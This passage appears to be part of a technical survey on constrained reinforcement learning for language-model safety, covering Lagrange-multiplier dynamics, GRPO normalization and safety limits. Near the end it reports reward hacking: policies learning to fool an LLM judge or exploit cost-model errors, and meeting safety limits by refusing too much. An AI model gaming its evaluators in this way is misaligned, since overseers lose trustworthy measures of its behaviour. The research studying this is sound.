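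But smoothing adds delay, which causes overshoot. Averaging over fifty batches to reduce noise may bring back the slow swings that the proportional term was meant to remove. Larger batches reduce noise without adding this delay, but they require more sampling. They matter most for the derivative term, which depends on the difference between two noisy measurements.

### Multipliers that stall near zero

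Safe RLHF's logarithmic update barely changes a multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period. In the earlier example, with a step size of 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the threshold, the multiplier takes about 110 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, and about 1,240 to climb from 0.01 to 1.

On an ordinary plot, this looks like a multiplier that barely moves while the cost rises. The basic update doesn't have this problem, because it changes the multiplier by the same amount whatever its current value. A developer who prefers to update the logarithm could set a minimum value for the multiplier, such as 0.1, and accept a small permanent penalty on cost.

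### The average policy and the last one

The standard guarantees for constrained problems apply to the average of all the policies that training passes through, meaning a policy that picks one saved version of the model at random for each prompt. Developers normally ship the last version instead. If a run alternates between violation rates of 0% and 20%, its average may meet a 10% limit while the shipped model has a rate of 20%.

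Moskovitz and colleagues show this kind of swing in a run of their "at most" version. They report that the swings are worse for thresholds in the middle of a score's range, and warn that averaging several runs on one plot can hide them, because the peaks of one run cancel the troughs of another. A developer should therefore look at each run separately.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, then

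$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The players circle the solution and drift outward. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 64% further from it after 100 updates than they were at the start. The policy and the multiplier can circle their solution in the same way.

An optimistic update corrects for this by predicting the other player's next move. In its simplest form, it replaces the latest excess $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If the excess falls from 0.3 to 0.1, this gives $2(0.1) - 0.3 = -0.1$, so the multiplier starts to fall while the policy is still slightly over the limit. These updates add up to the running total of the excess plus the latest excess. So for the multiplier, optimism amounts to PID control with equal proportional and integral coefficients and no derivative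 term.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that when both the policy and the multipliers use predictive steps, the last policy approaches the constrained solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of every response directly and that some policy does better than every limit requires. For a neural network policy, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution. The region's size depends on the errors in each policy update and on the lowest probability that the policy gives any response. That probability is tiny for long responses, so the guarantee may be of little use for a real language model.

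A two-response example illustrates the method. The riskier response earns more reward but may appear at most 30% of the time. The reference model produces it exactly 30% of the time, and the KL coefficient is 0.05. The optimistic updates converge, while the ordinary ones keep oscillating.

The order of the updates also matters in this example. If the policy and multiplier are each updated using the other's old value, a linear approximation near the solution shows the distance from it growing by about 2% per update on average. If the multiplier is updated first and the policy step uses its new value, the distance shrinks by about 1.5% per update. Ramirez and colleagues list the multiplier step first, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues update the multiplier after the policy, using the same batch. Switching the order requires no extra computation. A KL coefficient above about 0.13 would also stop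 the growth, because it adds curvature that damps the updates.

In their larger test, Li, Ju and Shroff used the reproduction of Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They trained the policy with ordinary PPO and applied the prediction only to the logarithm of the multiplier, so they didn't implement the full method they analysed. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made ordinary training unstable. The optimistic run met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary run ended up less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic model scored higher for both helpfulness and safety. The experiment supports the method as protection against a badly chosen step size, but it doesn't show that optimism gives a better final model, because it didn't include a comparison at well-tuned step sizes.

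If a run keeps oscillating, a developer can measure several late checkpoints on a large set of prompts and ship the best one that meets the limit. When training includes a KL penalty, each multiplier value has a single best policy, at least in theory, so the developer could average the multiplier over its last few cycles, fix it at that average and finish the run.

### How often this happens with language models

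Few published language-model runs include much detail about how the multiplier or the constrained quantity changed over time, and the models are small by current standards.

| Source | Run | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2, 128,000 training steps | Multipliers and scores swung widely in a run of the "at most" version |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 300 steps | Average length fell quickly and stayed near each of four budgets |
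| Du and colleagues | Adaptive version of their DPO method, 20 steps with a batch size of 16 | Multiplier rose while the cost was too high, then fell |
| Li, Ju and Shroff | 7-billion-parameter model, deliberately large step sizes | Ordinary updates ended with worse safety than optimistic ones |

The run by Du and colleagues behaved as it should, but twenty steps may be too few to show a complete cycle. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that training was insensitive to a tenfold change in the multiplier's step size, from 0.001 to 0.01, but neither the largest nor the smallest step size gave the multiplier much chance to overshoot severely. For the largest, they also lowered the cap, which limited how far the multiplier could overshoot. At the smallest, the multiplier would have needed at least 180 of the 300 steps to reach its cap of 0.3, even if every response had been the maximum length.

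Dhillon and colleagues also had trouble with learned multipliers, as did Dai, Chen and colleagues, but neither group reports how often this happened. Researchers also have a reason to show the old controller failing when they propose a new one, and to show a stable run when they propose a constrained method. The evidence justifies logging every multiplier, but developers can't use it to estimate how often one will fail in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

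## How normalization in GRPO changes the weight of a constraint

A multiplier can settle at a sensible value and still have the wrong effect on the policy. GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. If a developer adds the reward and cost together before this step, the multiplier's effect depends on how much each signal varies among the responses to one prompt.

### Summing first

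Girgis and colleagues use weights that sum to 1, so the combined score of a response is

$$S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k.$$

Suppose there is one constraint, and the reward and cost both have a weight of 0.5. Within a group, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the cost has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. (If both signals are 0 or 1, these are the spreads for a problem that the policy solves half the time and a rule that it breaks about 1% of the time.) The standard deviation of the combined score is

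$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{(0.5 \times 0.5)^2 + (0.5 \times 0.1)^2} \approx 0.255.$$

When the advantage is written in terms of standardized signals, each signal has an effective weight of $\lambda\sigma/\sigma_S$, which is $0.25/0.255 \approx 0.98$ for the reward and $0.05/0.255 \approx 0.20$ for the cost.

| Weights on reward and cost | Effective weights if summed first | Effective weights if standardized first |
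|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.98 and 0.20 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.78 and 0.62 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.49 and 0.87 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The five-to-one ratio in the first row is not in itself an error, because the original Lagrangian also multiplies raw signals by their weights and so gives less influence to a signal that varies less. Within one group, dividing by $\sigma_S$ scales the whole update without changing its direction. The problem is that $\sigma_S$ differs between groups, so the division scales their updates by different amounts.

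Suppose all eight responses in a group solve the problem and one breaks a rule. Their combined scores then differ only in the cost, and the response that broke the rule gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the weight on cost is 0.01 or 0.9. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that earned a small extra reward at each step for their predictions. Standardization cancelled the coefficient on that reward, and training collapsed at all three coefficients tested, which spanned a tenfold range.

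Correlation between reward and cost also changes their effective weights. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that components that offset each other can shrink the shared denominator toward zero and amplify noise. This is likely when the most helpful responses are also the most harmful. If both signals have a spread of 0.5 and equal weights, a correlation of 0.9 makes both effective weights about three times what they would be without correlation.

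The spreads of the rewards also change during training. *SAW* (2026) describes a tool-use run in which the spread of the correctness reward fell to almost nothing early on, while the spread of the format reward stayed much higher. A fixed weight can therefore have a different effect by the end of the run.

### The sensitivity theorem

Girgis and colleagues work out what happens to the policy update when one multiplier changes. For a given group, let $N_R$ be the gradient from the reward alone, before any division by a standard deviation, and $N_k$ the gradient from cost $k$. Summing first gives the update

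$$g = \frac{D}{\sigma_S}, \qquad D = \lambda_R N_R - \sum_k \lambda_k N_k,$$

and its response to a change in $\lambda_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{D}{\sigma_S^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, C_k).$$

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger penalty on cost $k$. The second term appears because changing $\lambda_k$ also changes $\sigma_S$. This rescales all of $D$, including the reward and every other constraint.

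The full theorem also accounts for the softmax that keeps the weights summing to 1. If $z_k$ is the number that the softmax converts into $\lambda_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} = \lambda_k\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} - \sum_j \lambda_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_j}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the reward and all the constraints. The subtracted sum reflects the fact that raising one weight lowers the others.

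Their method, Constrained GRPO, published in February 2026, standardizes each signal before applying the weights:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}.$$

The response to $\lambda_k$ is now $-N_k/\sigma_{C_k}$. Raising one weight still lowers the others through the softmax, but no multiplier changes another signal's denominator. The theorem describes a single update on a fixed group, so it doesn't prove that either version of training will satisfy its constraints.

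### Lava, batteries and cars

The first experiment simulates an agent on a 10-by-10 grid that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and the battery drains by 5% per step unless the agent stops to recharge. Stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below 10% are costs, each with a limit of 0.01.

When Girgis and colleagues summed before standardizing, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers, and at one point the goal and lava weights swapped order. When they standardized before summing, the results varied less across five random seeds, and the agent used more of the risk it was allowed, with violation rates rising toward their limits as the multipliers relaxed.

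They also tried fixed weights on lava. When they summed before standardizing, a weight of 0.01 eliminated nearly all lava visits, so larger weights made little difference. Standardizing first made the weight's effect more gradual and let the agent reach the goal more often.

The second experiment uses a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2. The benchmark score multiplies pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, by an average of softer measures such as progress and comfort. Constrained GRPO maximizes the softer measures and requires a 99% pass rate on each of three checks. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car must correct an error.

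| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Benchmark score as a multiplicative reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, standardized first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive multipliers, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive multipliers, standardized first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

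Adaptive multipliers made more difference than the order of standardization. However, Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights: the set shown here, based on the model's weaknesses before reinforcement learning, and equal weights, which did no better. A proper search might have found a much stronger fixed-weight model.

With adaptive multipliers, doing the standardization first raised the share of Stage 1 scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, still short of 99%. It also lowered the progress score from 0.868 to 0.796. PPO did slightly better on Stage 2, but made less progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its value function.

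The training curves are better evidence for the theory than the final scores. When the terms were summed before being standardized, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet compliance stayed below target and progress kept improving. A shared denominator can explain this, because if all 16 trajectories in a group pass every check, only the softer measures vary, and they produce full-sized advantages even when their weight is close to zero. When the terms were standardized before being summed, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions became more common around step 2,500, the collision multiplier rose sharply.

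### Short answers as the reward

The third experiment, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, reverses the usual roles by rewarding short responses and making correctness a constraint, along with correct format and giving an integer as the answer. Girgis and colleagues set the thresholds to stop the policy from shortening its responses at the expense of accuracy, not to imply that correctness matters only up to a point.

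The thresholds for format and integers were 99%. The correctness threshold rose with model size, from 75% at 1.5 billion parameters to 90% at 3 billion and 95% at 7 billion, because a threshold beyond a model's ability would make the problem infeasible. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems, with average length in brackets.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
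|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 (347) | 0.642 (753) | 0.891 (328) |
| GDPO | 0.629 (297) | 0.770 (330) | 0.768 (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 0.640 (247) | 0.751 (335) | 0.731 (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized first | 0.712 (293) | 0.802 (350) | 0.887 (257) |

GDPO also standardizes each reward separately, but its weights are fixed, so comparing it with the last row mostly tests the effect of the thresholds and multipliers. Comparing the last two rows tests the effect of the order of standardization. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO was 12 points less accurate, but its responses were half as long. A lower weight on length might have closed much of the accuracy gap, but the developer would have had to search for that weight.

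Girgis and colleagues report that the models met their thresholds on the training problems and did slightly worse on the test problems. But the 3-billion-parameter model's test accuracy was 10 points below the threshold.

Constrained GRPO performed less well in an independent test on a medical task. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a general practitioner, who must either treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. Constrained GRPO improved diagnostic accuracy from 48.5% under ordinary GRPO to 52.2%. But it still missed 82.1% of the 201 necessary referrals in the test set, only three fewer than ordinary GRPO, which missed 83.6%. Before training, the model missed 89.6%.

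Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6, which may have been too low. But a higher cap would not help in every group. The original model rarely referred anyone, and if none of the sampled responses in a group refers the patient, they all have the same referral cost. Subtracting the mean cost then gives zero for every response, so the constraint does not push the model toward referring, however large the multiplier is.

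### Separate standardization with fixed weights

Other researchers arrived at separate standardization without using constraints. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues prove that with very large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage from an unweighted sum is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so the most variable reward dominates. After separate standardization, each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage.

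In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when each reward was standardized separately during training.

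Liu, Dong and colleagues were concerned that GRPO's normalization loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO then standardizes the summed advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

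GDPO can still lose information. If two of three responses earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second, the two standardized rewards are equal and opposite for each response. With equal weights they add up to zero, so GDPO doesn't distinguish among the responses, although Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that it would.

In the tool-use experiment, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, but most of its responses were then over the length limit.

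Separate standardization is easy to try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that TRL, an open-source training library, has a setting for it.

### Faithful GRPO

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) combine separate standardization with adaptive multipliers in *Faithful GRPO*. They found that training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images raised its accuracy, but its reasoning often contradicted its final answer. They therefore required 95% of correct answers to follow from the reasoning, and set two further thresholds for how well the reasoning matched the image. Measuring consistency only on correct answers prevents the model from meeting the requirement with wrong answers that follow from its reasoning.

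| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and location rewards added, then standardized | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and location as multiplicative rewards | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Standardized first, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Standardized first, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers were enough to produce all of the improvement in consistency and more than half of the improvement in accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that separate standardization is the main cause. That is plausible, but the second row also lacks one of the image-matching scores used in the last two rows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of standardization.

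Compared with fixed multipliers, adaptive multipliers added 0.8 points of accuracy and made contradictions slightly more common. A threshold should have this effect, because the fixed version kept pushing consistency higher after it had reached 95%, while the adaptive version could shift weight to accuracy. But Kancheti and colleagues tested only one fixed setting, and better fixed weights might eliminate the 0.8-point difference.

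They also say, incorrectly, that separate standardization preserves a score that is the same for every response in a group. Subtracting the mean removes such a score in either method, as in the referral example.

*AP-GRPO* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination to reconstruct text from the speech of patients with conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Its constraint requires the policy to preserve clearly audible words and is enforced with a single multiplier.

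### What the policy optimizes instead

Separate standardization gives each multiplier a predictable effect, but the policy no longer maximizes the original Lagrangian. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge this. For a cost of 0 or 1, the difference is easy to calculate. If the policy breaks a rule with probability $p$ on some prompt, then with large groups the cost part of the update follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

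The policy is therefore lowering the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while the multiplier still responds to the average of $p$. Suppose the violation rate is 50% on one prompt and 1% on another. Reducing either rate by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the average of $p$ by the same amount, but the reduction on the second prompt lowers the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ about five times as much. If the multiplier settles, the average limit is still met, but the policy may have given up more reward than necessary to meet it.

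A second problem is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a standardized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward within the group. A hundredfold drop in that variance therefore raises the minimum noise a hundredfold.

Standardizing scores within a group amplifies noise when the scores are close together. This especially affects constraints, because a policy that has learned to comply produces responses with similar costs. Suppose a cost model scores every response in a group near 0.2, with a spread of 0.01 that is only measurement error. Standardization turns those errors into advantages as large as those from a real difference between safe and dangerous responses.

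Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but it usually does little to prevent this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a default of $10^{-6}$, ten thousand times smaller than the spread in this example. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) use a larger floor that grows with the average size of the scores. A floor of a quarter of that average would be 0.05 here and would make the advantages five times smaller. They tested their method on energy management in a hybrid vehicle, so its value for language models is unknown.

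### Leaving out the division

A developer can also subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. This variant is called Dr. GRPO, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the missing division as its main difference from GRPO. The update then follows the original Lagrangian, apart from clipping and sampling error, and each multiplier keeps its exact size.

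*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train agents that must complete tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. Each budget has its own multiplier, and all attempts in a group have the same budget. If the multiplier's penalty is 0.3, an attempt within the budget gets an advantage exactly 0.3 higher than an equally successful one that overspends.

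This penalty cancels out when every attempt exceeds the budget, so Lamb and colleagues add a second penalty, with a fixed coefficient, that grows with the excess. Of the eleven objectives they compared, this combination had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget. A fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount generally produced the best compliance. They trained every model without the division, so the experiment doesn't measure how much leaving it out helped.

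Success and overspending are both yes-or-no outcomes in their experiments, so the two signals are on comparable scales. The scales differed in Liu, Dong and colleagues' tool-use task, where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. When they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as with standard GRPO, but none of its responses had the correct format.

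## What a satisfied constraint does and does not guarantee

Even a multiplier that works exactly as intended controls only what training measures, usually the average score a cost model gives to responses to the training prompts. But a developer wants to know how often the released model will harm people. A policy can meet the limit and still do harm because bad responses are averaged with good ones, the cost model scores them incorrectly, or users send prompts unlike those in training. It can also meet the limit by refusing too many requests.

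### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

Suppose that 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other 10 have a cost of +5, where a cost above zero means unsafe. The average cost is −0.4, so the policy meets an average-cost limit of zero even though one response in ten is unsafe. If the 90 safe responses became refusals with a cost of −6, the average would fall to −4.9. The policy would then meet a much stricter limit while still producing the same ten unsafe responses.

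In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation". They scored the released Safe RLHF model with a cost model from the same project. Its average cost was −12.50, but 9.4% of its responses were unsafe by the same scores. They also started training from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Limiting the average cost did not make that model safer.

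The table shows which other kinds of limit catch the problem, and which miss it, in the example with 90 safe and 10 harmful responses.

| Limit | Value in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.4 | Yes |
| At most 5% of responses unsafe | 10% | No |
| Average cost at most 0, counting every safe response as 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Average cost plus a margin for sampling error at most 0 | −0.36 | Yes |
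| Average cost of the worst 10% at most 0 | 5 | No |

The simplest repair is to limit the share of unsafe responses, using yes-or-no costs as in the earlier worked example. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a limit of this kind when fine-tuning on example answers, without reinforcement learning. For each safety example, they measure the drop $\Delta_i$ in the log-probability of a known safe answer. They then require that

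$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > \tau] \le \alpha,$$

so at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may get worse by more than $\tau$. They prove that even if no cost can be negative, a limit of $\mu$ on the average allows almost $\mu/\tau$ of the examples to exceed $\tau$. An average limit of 0.05, for instance, lets nearly half of them exceed 0.1.

Reinforcement learning can use the yes-or-no indicator directly, because it needs only a score for each response. Supervised training needs a function with a slope, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with $\max\{1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\}$, which is never smaller than the indicator. With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the new constraint requires $\max\{\Delta_i, 0\}$ to average at most 0.005. This is much stricter than the original rule, since a drop of 0.01 on every example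 would violate it. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on data that was half harmful, and report that the method consistently outperformed earlier defences.

A yes-or-no cost treats a mild insult like instructions for a weapon. Peng and colleagues keep the severity. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max\{C, 0\}], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \min\{\lambda + \eta\, \mathbb{E}[\max\{C,0\}],\; \lambda_{\max}\}.$$

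In each batch, RePO trains the policy on reward alone for safe responses and on both reward and cost for unsafe ones. It applies the maximum to each response's cost, so the ten harmful responses in the example keep their penalty. The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues applies the maximum to the average cost, so it would be zero in the example.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this $\lambda$ can never fall. A language model gives some probability to almost any response, so a few violations will usually occur, and in a long training run $\lambda$ will tend to reach its cap. RePO is then equivalent to putting a fixed weight on a rectified cost.

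| Starting model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca rows are better evidence for rectification than the Llama rows, because the average costs are close but RePO still cut the share of unsafe responses from 9.4% to 3.9%. In the Llama rows, RePO also made the average cost much lower, so a stricter limit on the average might have produced some of the gain.

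The higher reward under RePO is surprising, because any policy that meets RePO's stricter requirement of no unsafe responses also has an average cost of at most zero. The best policy under the average limit should therefore be at least as helpful as the best one under RePO's requirement. Safe RLHF training probably stopped well short of its best policy, which would explain part of the gap.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further and give each training example its own multiplier. In the example, the multipliers for the ten harmful responses would rise while the other ninety stayed at zero. The limit may be impossible to meet for some examples, so the method can loosen it for example $i$ by an amount $u_i$, with a penalty proportional to $u_i^2$. They report fewer extreme violations with little loss of performance, again in supervised fine-tuning of small models.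 The method depends on returning to the same examples many times, so the multipliers would have little chance to adjust in a reinforcement-learning run that uses each prompt only once or twice.

### Bounds on the average and on the whole distribution

A measured average also contains sampling error, so a policy can appear to meet a limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training they require

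$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $K(\delta)$ is deliberately large. They then test the finished policy on $m$ held-out prompts and accept it only if

$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns no model. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$.

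The guarantee still concerns the average. With $\delta = 0.1$, the example's mean of −0.4 and standard deviation of 1.8 give an upper bound of +0.07 for 25 test responses and −0.36 for 4,000. The policy fails the small test and passes the large one, although one response in ten is harmful in both cases. A developer could bound the rate of harm by running a similar test on a yes-or-no cost.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This result is consistent with the guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, but 30 trials are too few to show that the rate is much lower.

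Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. For a policy $\pi$, let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of its responses do not exceed. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\{0,\; Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q) - Q_{\pi_\theta}(q)\}\, dq \ge \kappa.$$

The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model at each point in the distribution. The weights $w(q)$ can be uniform or count only the worst responses, such as the tenth with the highest cost.

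With uniform weights, this requirement is looser than a limit on the average, because it doesn't count any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose every reference response has a cost of 0, and training moves 90% of responses to −12 and the rest to +50. The integral is 10.8, which meets the $\kappa$ of 10 used in the experiments. The average is −5.8, which would fail the matching average limit of −10. According to the paper, its guarantee holds only if no part of the distribution gets worse, which should be nearly true by the end of training. Putting the weight on the worst responses leaves much less room for this failure.

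The results fit that reading. The cost model rated 93% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses safe after training with Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with uniform weights, and 97% after RAD with weight only on the worst responses. The last version improved the tail, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and won fewer comparisons on reward.

Fixed weights on raw costs allow the same compensation, because very safe responses earn credit that can offset harmful ones. Using yes-or-no or rectified costs removes this problem. Conditional rewards also avoid it, since a harmful response earns no reward however safe the others are. But neither fixed weights nor conditional rewards set the share of responses that remain harmful.

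### Errors in the cost model

All these limits apply to a cost model's scores, which are only as meaningful as the model itself. The HC-RLHF and RAD experiments trained their cost models on harmfulness rankings alone, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's scale a fixed zero. In the RAD experiments, the starting model's average cost was about zero, so "97% safe" roughly means that 97% of responses scored below that average. A high-confidence bound on such a score limits cost only relative to an arbitrary zero.

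Safety labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, but Dai and colleagues' cost model still put about 15% of test responses on the wrong side of it after the first round. Such errors can matter much more than their frequency suggests, because training favors responses with a high reward and a low measured cost. Suppose there are 100 ways to answer a dangerous question, and the cost model wrongly classifies 15 of them as safe. A policy that learned to use only those 15 would have a measured violation rate of zero, even though all its answers were unsafe.

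In the RePO experiments, GPT-4 gave much lower safety ratings than the cost model did, although the prompts were partly different and GPT-4 may simply be stricter. The two also ranked some methods differently, which is harder to explain by strictness alone. Peng and colleagues tested SACPO, which uses DPO to align a model for helpfulness and safety in turn. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, by 90.6% to 80.7%, but GPT-4 rated SACPO safer, by 59.5% to 51.2%. Safe RLHF had trained against a cost model from the same family as the one that scored it, which may have inflated its score.

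*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides direct evidence of a policy exploiting a judge. Small Qwen2.5 policies attempted school mathematics problems, and their only reward was the confidence of a judge, another language model, that the solution was correct. The judge did not have the reference answer. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

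| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judges' acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one typical case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When the reward was based on the true answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller policy made no clear gain but avoided the collapse it suffered under the weakest judges.

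Wang used acceptance as a reward, but if a developer had instead required 90% acceptance from the OLMo judge, the policy with 2% accuracy would have met the requirement. A constraint does have one advantage over a reward, because it gives the policy no incentive to raise acceptance beyond the threshold. The policy may therefore never need to exploit the judge if it can reach the threshold through genuine improvement, but with a higher threshold, exploiting the judge may be the only way to comply.

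A fixed weight maintains the incentive to exploit measurement errors no matter how low the measured cost is. A conditional reward removes that incentive above its threshold, but it gives the full reward to any response that fools the judge just enough to pass. Better measurement helps all three approaches. Within each judge family that Wang tested, larger judges were fooled less, although judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters varied widely between families.

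### New prompts

Ramirez and colleagues list objections to their own position, including that a model can meet a requirement on its training data but violate it in use. They reply that requirements enforced by penalties may not generalize any better.

Few language-model experiments measure this gap directly. Girgis and colleagues did so in a mathematics experiment, where one model met its accuracy threshold on the training problems but missed it by 10 points on the test problems.

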